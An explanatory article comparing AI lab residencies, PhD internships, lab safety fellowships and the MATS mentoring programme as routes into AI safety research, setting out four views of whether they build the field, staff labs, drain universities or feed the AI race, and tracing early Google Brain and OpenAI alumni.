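# Residencies, internships and fellowships at AI labs as routes into safety research

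## The five routes and how they differ

Since 2016, AI companies have run training programmes for people who want to do AI research. They began with residencies, apprenticeships and internships for doctoral students, and later added fellowships in AI safety. Their researchers also supervise newcomers in programmes run by nonprofits. These routes move people and ideas between universities and companies, and observers disagree about which direction is more common. A programme may train researchers who then take safety work into a university, or it may mainly help a company find staff.

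Here, a frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to find and reduce the harm they could do. Capabilities work mainly aims to make AI systems more powerful or efficient. A paper on using a neural network to design better neural networks, co-written by one of Google's first residents, was clearly capabilities work. Other projects are harder to classify because the label depends on the aim. For example, fellows in Anthropic's safety programme have built agents that find exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts. Anthropic counts this as safety research because it shows what misuse could look like, though attackers would presumably find the same agents useful.

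### Why newcomers look to the labs

For years, newcomers to safety research had few professors to turn to for guidance. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the AI publication Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human values, as "very fringe". Stuart Russell founded one of the early academic centers for this work, UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, only in 2016.

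Meanwhile, frontier models became too large for most researchers outside companies to train. Less than a decade ago, a handful of GPUs (the processors that do the computing) was enough to train a language model, but a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000, according to Transformer. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) credits industry with over 90% of 2025's notable frontier models. Reading the papers is only a partial substitute for working at these companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems, according to United Nations University. Most experience with large models was therefore gained inside companies, though access varies there too, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics do.

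Good supervision is scarce everywhere. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that it matters because testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether the idea is promising. They think professors in top departments are as good at mentoring as senior team leads in industry and give students more freedom, because labs often set their agendas from the top down. But each professor can take only a limited number of students. A forum post, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, cites 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that point to a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise juniors.

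### One example of each route

A residency is a fixed-term paid research post inside a company for people new to machine learning research, usually lasting six to twelve months. An early example is the Brain Residency, named after the Google Brain research team. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) described a 12-month programme for people ranging from new graduates to PhDs and industry veterans, in subjects from computer science to biology. Google compared it to a year of a Master's or PhD in deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Residents began with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes and a short project of a week or less. They then chose longer projects from a prepared list or their own ideas, and Google assigned suitable mentors. Google encouraged them to publish in leading venues. It also paid them a salary, with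 signing and completion bonuses, according to a copy of the 2018 call on the opportunities site Mladiinfo.

An in-house apprenticeship puts more weight on study. The company first teaches people, or pays them to teach themselves, and then supervises a project. OpenAI ran two such programs, Scholars and Fellows. It offered Scholars, who came from groups underrepresented in science and engineering, a stipend for three months of full-time study, cloud-computing credits and a mentor for at least an hour a week by video (OpenAI, 2018). In return, each Scholar wrote a weekly blog post and released an open-source project. Fellows had closer ties to the company. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) describes a paid six-month program for people without a formal background in AI, who would spend two months on a curriculum and a research proposal and four months carrying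 out the proposal.

In the third route, the PhD internship, a doctoral student spends some months at a company while still enrolled at a university. Students in Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* work with a host team at a Google office for 12 to 24 weeks. They join existing projects, which Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2026* describes as aligned to company priorities. Google prefers applicants who have published, but it does not list writing a paper among the duties.

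In a lab fellowship, a lab funds and mentors people who are not on its staff, and they usually work with models that anyone can download or pay to use. When Anthropic announced its Fellows Program, it told applicants that they would "not be officially employed by Anthropic". In the 2025 call for a later cohort, it named a third-party talent partner as the employer. The fellows work full-time on safety questions that match Anthropic's priorities. Mentors pitch ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor, aiming to produce a paper or other public output.

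An external mentoring programme is run by a nonprofit and pairs newcomers with mentors, many of whom work at labs. The largest discussed here is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, now Machine Alignment Transparency and Security). Its mentors for the winter 2027 cohort include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and independent groups. Applicants choose among "streams", each of which brings mentors and participants together around a shared research agenda, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Mentors and applicants rank one another, and the rankings determine the offers. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, participants then spend 12 weeks on an independent project with a mentor's guidance, usually writing a research plan midway and giving a talk at the end. Some stay on for a funded extension of six or twelve months.

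### Timeline

- October 2015: Google launches the Brain Residency. The first residents arrive in June 2016.
- January 2018: applications close for the first class under a new name, the Google AI Residency, which takes in more of the company's research teams. Google (2018) later put the change down to rapid growth.
- March 2018: OpenAI opens the Scholars programme. In May it invites applications for a further cohort of Fellows.
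- Late 2021: MATS begins supporting researchers, by the dating in *Applying to MATS*.
- April 2022: the first cohort of the OpenAI Residency is due to start. OpenAI presents it as a successor to Scholars and Fellows, with less coursework and more work on active projects.
- March 2025: planned start of the first Anthropic Fellows.
- April 2026: OpenAI (2026) announces a Safety Fellowship, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027.

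The programmes at the top of this list offered general training in deep learning rather than in safety. The first Brain residents worked on problems such as sharpening low-resolution images, and OpenAI offered its 2018 Fellows topics like robotics and generative models. A few residents worked on subjects close to safety. Among those Google profiled, Jacob Buckman had worked on resisting adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and Sara Hooker on the transparency of algorithms. Any safety research that early alumni carried into universities was therefore probably a by-product of their general training. MATS and the two fellowships, by contrast, recruit people specifically for safety research.

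### The routes side by side

The terms below apply to the named programmes in the years given. Other programmes of the same kind, and later editions of the named ones, may differ.

| Route and example | Who pays | Who employs the participant | Who proposes the project | Which models or computing | Is publication expected? | Position on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency: Google Brain / Google AI (2016–2018) | Google | Google, for a fixed term | The resident, from a prepared list or from scratch | Google's internal infrastructure | Encouraged | Employee at the end of a contract, so a job seeker unless Google makes an offer |
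| In-house apprenticeship: OpenAI Scholars and Fellows (2018) | OpenAI | Scholars receive a stipend; Fellows hold a paid apprenticeship at OpenAI | Scholars with their mentors; Fellows write their own proposal | Scholars use cloud credits; Fellows can work within a research team | Scholars must release a project; no stated duty for Fellows | Job seeker |
| PhD internship: Google Student Researcher (2026) | Google | Google, while the student stays enrolled | The host team | Depends on the host team | Not a listed duty | Enrolled student |
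| Lab fellowship: Anthropic Fellows (2025–2026) | Anthropic | An outside talent partner (2025 terms) | Mentors pitch; the fellow chooses and shapes | Mainly open models and public interfaces | Yes, a paper or other public output | Job seeker |
| External mentoring programme: MATS (winter 2027) | MATS | Nobody; the stipend is a grant | The participant with a mentor, within the stream's agenda | A compute budget, with no promise of lab access | A plan and a talk are customary; no stated duty to publish | Job seeker, unless enrolled elsewhere or accepted for the extension |

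The row for residencies covers programmes that differ between companies. OpenAI hires its residents as full-time employees for six months. It built the programme as a path to a permanent job and has described the programme's goal as a "talent discovery engine".

### Why the last day matters

The right-hand column matters most for the question of return, because it largely determines what happens by default. An intern takes what they learnt back to an unfinished thesis, and a company that wants to keep them has to wait or talk them out of the degree. A resident or fellow needs an income when the term ends, and the lab that has just mentored them is the employer who knows their work best. Going to a university instead would mean a fresh application and, for a PhD, much less money. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical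 staff.

Admission rules widen the gap. Google reserves its Student Researcher posts for students who will not seek full-time work straight afterwards, and rules out converting the post into a job. OpenAI, by contrast, gave priority to Fellows applicants who could join full-time after the programme, and Schiavo and colleagues sent anyone in the middle of a degree to the internship instead. By 2019 OpenAI was promising each Scholar an interview for a full-time job. Meta's *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program* barred residents from studying at a university at the same time. In Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025), Jackie Hehir, who manages OpenAI's residency, says that residents aren't people pursuing PhDs in machine learning. The OpenAI and Meta programmes therefore tended to admit people who had no university place waiting for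 them. If few of their alumni end up in universities, these admission rules are part of the reason.

The categories overlap. In 2019 OpenAI wanted interns in the final year of a degree who could start work within a year of the internship, so these students were still enrolled but had only a few months of study left. Google's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* is for students in their penultimate year, and Google directs those in earlier years to its Student Researcher posts. Anthropic was open to fellows who still had coursework to finish, as long as they could spend 40 hours a week on research.

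These differences affect how to read a placement rate, the share of participants who later hold a given kind of job. If half of a programme's alumni end up in labs, that suggests a much stronger pull towards labs if they were enrolled students than if they were all looking for work. In either case, the rate doesn't show what would have happened to the same people, posts and research without the programme.

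### What can go back to a university

People can return to universities as students, postdocs or faculty. Published work and tools can reach universities even if the people who made them never do. Academics can also take up research questions that a lab posed or a former intern brought back. A programme can lead to one of these without the others.

Fellowships can produce teaching materials and tools that universities can use without hiring any fellows. A number of OpenAI's summer 2018 Fellows joined its staff, and OpenAI then released part of their introductory curriculum as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free tutorial on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does well) that university teachers could use. Anthropic's fellows have released a tool that partly traces the internal steps by which a language model reaches an output, and academic groups can run it on supported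 models.

A resident's return to university can be harder to interpret than it looks. *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) quotes Melody Guan, a resident in the first class, who enrolled in Stanford's computer science programme after Google. By her own account, she had already planned to do a PhD, and the residency changed her subject from statistics to computer science.

Research questions are the least visible of the three. Gleave and colleagues argue that a PhD teaches students how to carry out research successfully but does little to help them judge whether a result matters for safety. They suggest an internship with an industry safety team as one remedy. A student who follows that advice may return with a new research problem but no paper. The link can be more formal in France, where student posts at Google DeepMind in Paris and Grenoble may lead to PhDs that the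 company and a French institution supervise jointly. The student would be based at a university while the company helped choose the research question, but a placement rate would record only the university position.

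## Four views of what these programmes do

Everyone in this debate accepts that labs hire some of the people they train, but they disagree about how many and whether this is good. Four views are common. The field-building view is that the programmes supply researchers and results to the whole safety field, of which the labs are only one part. The staffing view is that the programmes mainly supply the labs, where safety researchers are most useful. People who hold the academic-loss view agree that the labs gain most, and say that universities lose students, teachers and independent critics as a result. The race view is that the programmes may harm safety itself, because each recruit strengthens a company that is racing to build more powerful AI.

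The four views overlap in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and MATS each give reasons that fit more than one of them.

### Building a field beyond the labs

When Anthropic announced its Fellows Program, it argued that the work ahead "requires a broader pool of researchers". It wanted to reach engineers and researchers, especially in mid-career, who were interested in safety but did not know how to move into it. Its staff had already worked informally with outside collaborators, finishing about a dozen projects over the previous year, and many of these appeared at top venues. The pilot was to take 10 to 15 fellows, and Anthropic wanted each to leave as first or joint first author of a safety paper. For someone without a doctorate, such a paper is a credential that universities and nonprofits can judge for themselves. In its call for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered four months instead of the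 pilot's six, but still promised to consider people "regardless of previous experience".

OpenAI used similar language in April 2026. It presented its Safety Fellowship as support for "independent safety and alignment research", ranked research ability above credentials, and invited applicants from social science, privacy and cybersecurity as well as computer science. Fellows are expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. A university group can probably repeat and extend work that relies only on tools any customer can buy, but the fellows don't gain experience of working on frontier models from inside the lab.

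MATS also aims to do more than supply labs with staff. After interviewing employers across the field, MATS Research recommended placing people who want to work on AI governance directly with congressional offices, think tanks and government agencies. It also wants alumni who can "eventually mentor others". Employers told it that they mostly want researchers who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda, but MATS Research suggests that people who set new agendas may be more valuable to the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS counts new nonprofit research organisations among the programme's most valuable results.

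Some funders think the benefits compound. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025) wrote that "today's fellowship participant becomes tomorrow's program director", and that three months of a fellow's pay is cheap compared with the value of a changed career. Hazell was then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, and he credits a fellowship with his own start in the field, so he knows these programmes at first hand and has an obvious interest in them. When a commenter asked what he was developing the talent for, he replied that participants can take many roles outside government and AI companies, though this does not show how many do.

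The field-building view is right only if either a good share of alumni work outside the labs and stay there, or outsiders use the papers and tools that alumni leave behind. The programmes also have to reach people who would otherwise have stayed out of safety research. Another difficulty is that companies fund work they care about. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that such collaborations speed up "progress towards our AI safety priorities". A hundred new researchers who all worked on Anthropic's questions would make the field larger but not much more varied.

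### Staffing the labs while there is time

The case for sending people to the labs starts with urgency. In a public exchange about how MATS should measure its effects, Ryan Kidd opposed a suggestion that it admit some strong applicants by lottery. "We are racing against time," he wrote. On his median estimate, only a few years remain before AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, so "every MATS cohort counts". He also argued that mentors volunteer their time and that good mentors seem to be much rarer than good participants, so a slightly weaker cohort could waste mentors' time, the programme's scarcest resource. He described the main goal of MATS as getting talented people into safety careers as fast as possible.

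Kidd defended moving people into safety research quickly. He did not single out labs as the best destination, but his argument favours them because they have the most powerful models, many of the mentors and the money to hire immediately. A doctorate takes years, and Kidd estimated that someone starting one now might finish too late to help.

Employers also describe a shortage. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS conducted the 23 interviews mentioned earlier, which covered labs, nonprofits, funders, think tanks and government bodies. Because experienced supervisors are so scarce, these organisations look for people who can work almost unaided. They also trust the word of a colleague who has worked with a candidate more than degrees, interviews or even publications. A fellowship gives a mentor months to watch someone work, and MATS Research thinks this is why fellowships matter so much as "hiring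 pipelines". Hazell, a funder, says people regularly ask him to recommend candidates, and he often has fewer names than he would like.

Some employers wanted to go further and suggested four-week work trials, which would screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. Others found even three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. The staffing and field-building views would lead to different programme designs here, because a month may be enough to judge a candidate but is hardly enough to write a paper that anyone else could use.

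Some work exists only inside a company. MATS Research distinguishes researchers, who test new ideas about safety, from the engineers who put those ideas into products. An engineer who reduces a model's harmful outputs must avoid making it worse at coding or at following instructions, and MATS Research says this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". Some research-minded jobs are just as tied to one employer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving the funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

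The same interviews weaken the staffing view. Labs fill most of those engineering posts from their existing workforce, because the work requires years of industry experience and knowledge of company systems. So fellows have the most trouble getting the jobs for which the argument for working inside a lab is strongest. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had reached internal limits on headcount. At such an employer, another good candidate probably displaces someone else rather than enlarging the safety team. MATS chose the interviewees and calls the results a synthesis of impressions, so the interviews do not show how common either problem is.

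A safety team also needs influence. Under an online essay about AI safety careers, a commenter called titotal argued that the people shaping advanced AI are the ones who build the models at frontier companies, and that it hardly matters what safety people believe if they have no significant say in how AI gets built. This is a gap in the staffing view. Its supporters need to show three things that a list of alumni with lab jobs does not: that the recruits do safety work, that a lab would otherwise have left the posts empty or filled them with weaker people, and that the company acts on what its safety staff find.

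### What universities lose

The academic critique of company money is older than most safety programmes, and it began with grants to professors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the way big technology companies fund universities with the way tobacco companies once did. In the 1950s the tobacco industry set up an organisation to support independent research on smoking and health, and by 1986 it had supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the work was good, but lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous. They looked instead for other explanations of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. Funding decisions like these could bias a body of research without any scientist faking a result.

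Litigation revealed tobacco companies' motives, but nobody has comparable documents from technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim about intent. They believe that "industry funding warps academia regardless of intentionality", because professors who need grants will lean towards questions that funders like. To show how widespread the funding is, they recorded the ties of the 267 tenure-track computer science researchers at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to 14 companies, including Google and OpenAI.

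| Faculty | Had won direct funding or awards | Had any financial tie, including PhD funding, internships and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science researchers | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those with an AI ethics or fairness paper, 2015 to April 2020 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages exclude faculty whose websites gave too little information. As a share of all faculty, the 84% falls to 47% and the 97% to 65%. All four departments are elite, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

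This study counts an internship as a tie to industry, just as it counts a salaried job. If a doctoral student interned at Google, finished a thesis and became a professor, Abdalla and Abdalla would record another tie, while a field-builder would call the same person a success. Abdalla and Abdalla worry that repeated, pleasant contact with a company's outlook makes people more likely to share it, though they do not suggest that a PhD grant consciously biases a professor ten years later. The study counts ties but does not test whether professors with them reach different conclusions from professors without them. Such a comparison was barely possible for AI ethics, where the study found only one researcher without a tie.

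Early readers of the paper objected that peer review would catch any bias. Abdalla and Abdalla answered that medicine also has peer review, yet people in public health did not regard it as a solution to tobacco money. They would rather cut the financial links as far as possible. But they concede that critical work on these systems is nearly impossible unless companies grant access, so academics who want to do good must accept a conflict of interest. People who join lab programmes give much the same reason for joining. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer laws that make companies open their systems to unaffiliated researchers.

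Whittaker (2021) starts from that dependence in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few firms control, and that those firms can therefore shape what outsiders know about the technology. She compares this to the Cold War, when the US military influenced what American academics studied and punished some who dissented. She thinks the industry's dominance puts critics inside and outside universities in "a treacherous position". If she is right, sending a fellow back to a university solves only part of the problem, because the fellow's research would still depend on company models.

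A company can also shape a field just by choosing which researchers to support. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how firms can support "otherwise earnest researchers" whose work already suits their interests. The money helps these researchers publish and get promoted, and in time they hold senior posts from which they influence the rest of the field. A fellowship in which lab staff choose the applicants and propose the projects could plausibly work the same way, even if every fellow were honest.

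Some evidence suggests that companies' priorities differ from those of the wider field. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate safety research tends to focus on problems before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, more than on later ones, such as bias in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Companies generally published fewer papers than universities but had an outsized share of the citations, and their lead was even greater in research on safety and reliability. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular. Companies' high citation counts could mean that they have captured the field or simply that they have the best models and engineers,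 so the counts alone are weak evidence of capture.

The loss of people is better documented. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new PhDs in the field now go straight into industry. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* reports that Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups. Departures were concentrated in the departments that train the most influential students. Professors may also take students with them. When Geoffrey Hinton moved from the University of Toronto to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students went with him, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

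Researchers who leave universities for industry tend to be young and successful. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model by Jurowetzki and colleagues, based on nearly seven million papers. In it, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Schneier and Sanders fear for the "independent critique and ethical scrutiny" that universities are supposed to provide. Some senior people used to split their time between a company and a university, so they kept teaching. Fortune (2025) found professors divided over whether these dual posts are disappearing. One of them, Bari of New York University, blamed their decline on companies that offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

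None of these figures isolates the effect of a residency or an internship. If 70% of new PhDs go to industry anyway, an internship may mainly affect which company they join. Gofman and Jin's count stops in 2018, before the current safety fellowships existed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* notes that academics constantly move to corporate labs and back, but it doesn't count the moves in either direction.

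Independent criticism may suffer even before anyone leaves academia for a lab. In July 2026 Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who had recently been at MIT, told the Washington Post that just knowing the companies are hiring can narrow what people choose to study. He said most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic". Casper has sworn off working for Big Tech, but he would still accept a lab's money through a third party because federal science funding has become so uncertain. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) also quotes Brad Carson, a former university president who now chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs. Carson said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the firms, so nobody can check the claim, but it is more believable because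 it goes against the interest of one of his own backers.

Policymakers may not know how independent their advisers are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed their for-profit affiliations. One response is to train people outside the labs. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study about research on human subjects in AI safety and ethics, a policy manager at a nonprofit describes funding student fellowships at universities, on the grounds that universities offer ethical oversight and neutrality. Another interviewee thought that safety researchers may be prejudiced against academia because they believe much of the good work has come from elsewhere. If that prejudice is common, some newcomers would go to the labs regardless of what the programmes did.

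The academic-loss view is therefore right only if the programmes draw away people who would otherwise have stayed in universities, or change what people study after they return. It must also be true that nobody else does the critical work those people would have done.

### "A talent program for Anthropic"

The race view's best-known slogan comes from a forum comment by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development: "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic". She meant the whole approach to AI safety within effective altruism (EA), not MATS or any other single programme. EA is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied many safety researchers. Elmore was replying to *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025), posted two days earlier, in September 2025, which argued that EA still had something to offer.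 Koehler, who works for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had praised the movement for keeping its methods and goals "constantly up for re-negotiation". Elmore wrote that Anthropic's agenda was never up for renegotiation and that young people in the movement were scared to disagree with it.

Ben West, another commenter, was also often annoyed by people who prefer the pay and status of a frontier lab. But the lab teams that deal with misuse usually seemed to him to be less than a quarter EAs, while the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on were more than 80% EAs. Elmore answered that there was plenty of useful technical work to do in theory, but that in practice "working at a frontier lab is the attractor". They were partly addressing different questions, West who fills various teams and Elmore where training leads, so both could be right.

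Elmore had made the point more bluntly a month earlier, in the comments under Hazell's essay. "Recruiting for Anthropic is bad," she wrote, so the return on talent programmes might be negative. Michael Dickens called this a legitimate concern. He cited figures in which most MATS alumni worked on safety and a minority on capabilities. He said he was nervous even about safety work inside AI companies, but guessed that it still does more good than harm.

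A separate forum debate about capacity-building, the participants' term for bringing people and money into the field, produced a more detailed argument. One contributor suggested that earlier capacity-building had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count as results, it has probably done more harm than good so far. Another replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the movement that warned about the risks, and that without it the world would be facing the same dangers with less awareness of them. The same person doubted that today's programmes speed up AI by much, because the industry now attracts so much money and interest for other reasons. Another argument is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so an extra person makes more difference to safety.

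Those replies deal mainly with alumni who switch to capabilities work and are less convincing about alumni who stay in safety. One contributor worried about research that makes current models reliable enough to deploy without addressing how a system far smarter than people should behave. Such research might help a company release stronger models sooner. The contributor no longer held the most extreme form of this view but knew people who did. Another proposed a rough test of whether a programme places people where the incentives favour more powerful AI or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. A lab fellowship looks worse than a university post by that test, even if every fellow works on safety.

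The race view also assumes that the labs are racing and that this affects their staff, as some former staff say. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon had resigned after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Because he worked on model training, his warning bears on the race but is weak evidence about what becomes of safety fellows. Mrinank Sharma's account is more relevant to them because he led the Anthropic team that researches safeguards. In a farewell letter that The Decoder quoted, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Farewell letters can't show how common that feeling is among current staff.

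Even if both men are right, the race view holds only if alumni are hard to replace and speed up the labs by more than their safety work reduces the danger. Nobody has made that comparison. The staffing view also depends on alumni being hard to replace. If a lab could easily have hired someone just as good, the alumnus has added little to either the race or safety.

### Where the views part

People who hold the staffing view or the race view largely agree about where alumni go. A high rate of lab hiring would please the first group and alarm the second, but it could not show which group is right. Four questions distinguish the views better.

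1. Where did people go? The field-building view predicts that many alumni work in universities, nonprofits and government, and the other three predict that most end up in labs. The answer depends on when one looks, since an intern who returns to finish a thesis may join a lab the day after handing it in.
2. What work got out? If outsiders use a fellow's paper or tool, the field has gained something even if the fellow now works at a lab. Defenders of universities would also ask whether any of the published work is unwelcome to the company that paid for it.
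3. Who chose the questions, and did alumni stay in safety research? A professor who spends a career on a problem that a lab posed counts as a gain for universities on the first question and perhaps not on this one. The race view depends heavily on the second half, because alumni who move to capabilities work are its clearest evidence.
4. What would have happened anyway? Each view credits or blames the programmes for careers that might have gone the same way without them, and the main safety programmes have published no comparison groups that would help. The question covers jobs and research as well as people: whether the lab would have hired someone else, and whether another group would have written the same paper a few months later.

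## Where the early residents and apprentices at Google and OpenAI went

Google and OpenAI launched their first training programmes between 2015 and 2018, so the earliest alumni have had time to change jobs more than once. Google reported that its first residents either joined its staff or went on to PhD programmes. It did not say how many took each route, but at least a quarter of the class seem to have gone to universities. OpenAI reported hiring most of its first twelve Fellows, and by 2022 it was advertising its residency as a path to a job at the company. Few of the early participants at either company worked on safety.

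### A year at Google Brain

Google created the residency to train "the next generation of deep learning researchers", a goal that did not specify who would employ them afterwards. Colin Raffel, who joined the first class straight after a doctorate on machine learning for music, compared it to a year of a PhD. He read papers for an hour or two each morning, wrote code for experiments during the day, and reported to several people who acted as his advisers.

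The main difference from a university was scale. As a doctoral student, Raffel had spent a lot of time getting the most out of a single GPU. At Google he could run experiments on dozens or even hundreds. His first project was a way for a model to shorten a sequence by deciding which items to keep, and it worked only on a toy problem. He then built the same idea into attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out the relevant parts of its input. Several Google teams already had systems that used attention, so he could test his version in four codebases, which a doctoral student working alone could hardly have done. The project resulted in a conference paper.

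The programme grew quickly. Google took 27 residents in 2016. The second class had 35 according to Metz and Liu, and 36 according to Dean (2017), writing two months later in *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research*. The 2018 class was the first to join teams across Google's offices worldwide. By November 2019, as the third class finished, the programme had nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to Meckley (2019) in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*. Google also planned to let the next residents extend their stay from 12 months to as many as 18.

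### Staff jobs and PhDs

When the first class finished in July 2017, two of its members, Metz and Liu, reported that many were staying at Google Brain as full-time employees. Others were starting PhDs at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley, Cornell, Oxford, New York University, Toronto and Carnegie Mellon.

No numbers were given, but the seven universities named imply at least seven new doctoral students, or about a quarter of the class. The true share could well be higher, because the universities were only examples. Some residents, like Raffel, already had a doctorate, so the share among those who could still do one must have been higher than the share of the whole class. This is better evidence for the field-building view than one might expect from a company-funded programme with no formal tie to a university.

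Google's later descriptions were vaguer. Meckley wrote that alumni had succeeded in PhD programmes, academia, non-profits and industry, and that many had become full-time Google researchers. This does not show whether the third class split the same way as the first, or whether the programme, by then almost four times the size, sent more people to universities or just hired more.

A PhD was a natural next step for many residents. The programme admitted new graduates, and a year of research that led to papers made for a strong application. Meta called its own residency "ideal preparation" for top graduate programmes in machine learning. It did not convert residencies into permanent jobs, although residents could interview for posts elsewhere in the company. Meta's residents therefore had more reason than Google's to prepare a university application before the year ended.

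Google competed with universities for researchers like Raffel. When he started there, he still planned to do a postdoc, a temporary research post that often comes before a professorship, but in 2017 he stayed at Brain as a research scientist instead. He liked being free to choose his topics, publish openly and work with leading researchers, and he had what he called "effectively unlimited resources". He wrote that his new job differed from a postdoc only in that he would teach no formal courses.

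Raffel's case is about as clear an example as people who hold the academic-loss view could find. He could keep publishing much as he would have at a university, so the immediate loss was to the students he would have taught. That loss was only partial, because he looked forward to mentoring residents and interns, some of whom would go back to universities.

Jobs like his depended on Google's willingness to pay for open-ended research. *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a former Brain employee, explains why Google paid for it. The research brought prestige, which helped with hiring, and occasionally produced breakthroughs worth a great deal of money. Publishing it also advanced fields from which Google expected to profit. The essay argues that tighter budgets and competition from OpenAI had weakened all these reasons by the end of 2022.

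According to the essay, most early machine learning researchers had taught themselves after training in other fields, but by 2022 most new research hires came straight from PhDs in machine learning. If that is right, Google had less need to turn physicists and biologists into machine learning researchers itself. This is a plausible reason for the residency's disappearance, but the essay does not discuss the programme, and it is unclear when or why Google ended it. Google was still expanding the residency in late 2019 and merged Brain into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

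### How little of the Google work was about safety

The residents who started PhDs in 2017 had mostly learned to build and train better neural networks. Dean and Phillips listed the 21 papers that the first class had submitted by January of that year. Judging by the titles, only one came close to safety research, a paper on a more interpretable type of language model. The rest were on subjects like image generation, music, protein structure and ways to train networks.

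Later classes did a little more work related to safety. In 2018, Google highlighted four results from the second class, and two had some bearing on safety. One was an algorithm that let robots learn while avoiding situations they could not get out of. The other showed that images altered to fool a computer can also fool people who see them only briefly. Of the five projects that Meckley described from the third class, one helped models recognise data unlike anything in their training, and another looked partly at whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

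These are four of the nine projects that Google chose to highlight, and the nine are not a representative sample of what residents did. The four dealt with reliability in fairly ordinary systems. None was about how people could keep control of an AI more capable than they are, the problem that later safety programmes often start from.

Some residents were already interested in safety when they arrived. Julius Adebayo, a resident in the second class, had earned master's degrees in computer science and technology policy before the residency, which gave him a year among experts. In a profile by Google (2017), he said he was interested in research that could help guarantee that machine learning is safe and reliable in the real world. He had focused on bias, privacy and security, and interpretability, which is the study of how a model reaches its outputs.

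Raffel moved towards safety research only after the residency. He turned down a university post and joined Ian Goodfellow's group at Brain, which worked on machine learning security and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it). Any count that treats a company job as a loss to safety research would therefore misclassify him.

### OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows

In its 2018 call for Scholars, OpenAI said it hoped that some would join the company, but that it wanted the programme "to improve diversity in the field at large". It offered each of six to ten Scholars $7,500 a month and $25,000 in Amazon computing credits. They could work remotely from anywhere in a US time zone, which suited people whose family or other obligations kept them from moving to San Francisco. One selection criterion was how much the grant would help an applicant do something they could not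 do otherwise.

Eight people completed the first class, and OpenAI wrote that all of them were "going on to work or teach within machine learning". Such a complete count is rare among these programmes, but the phrase could cover a job at OpenAI, a post at a start-up or a teaching job at a college. OpenAI did not say how many people took each.

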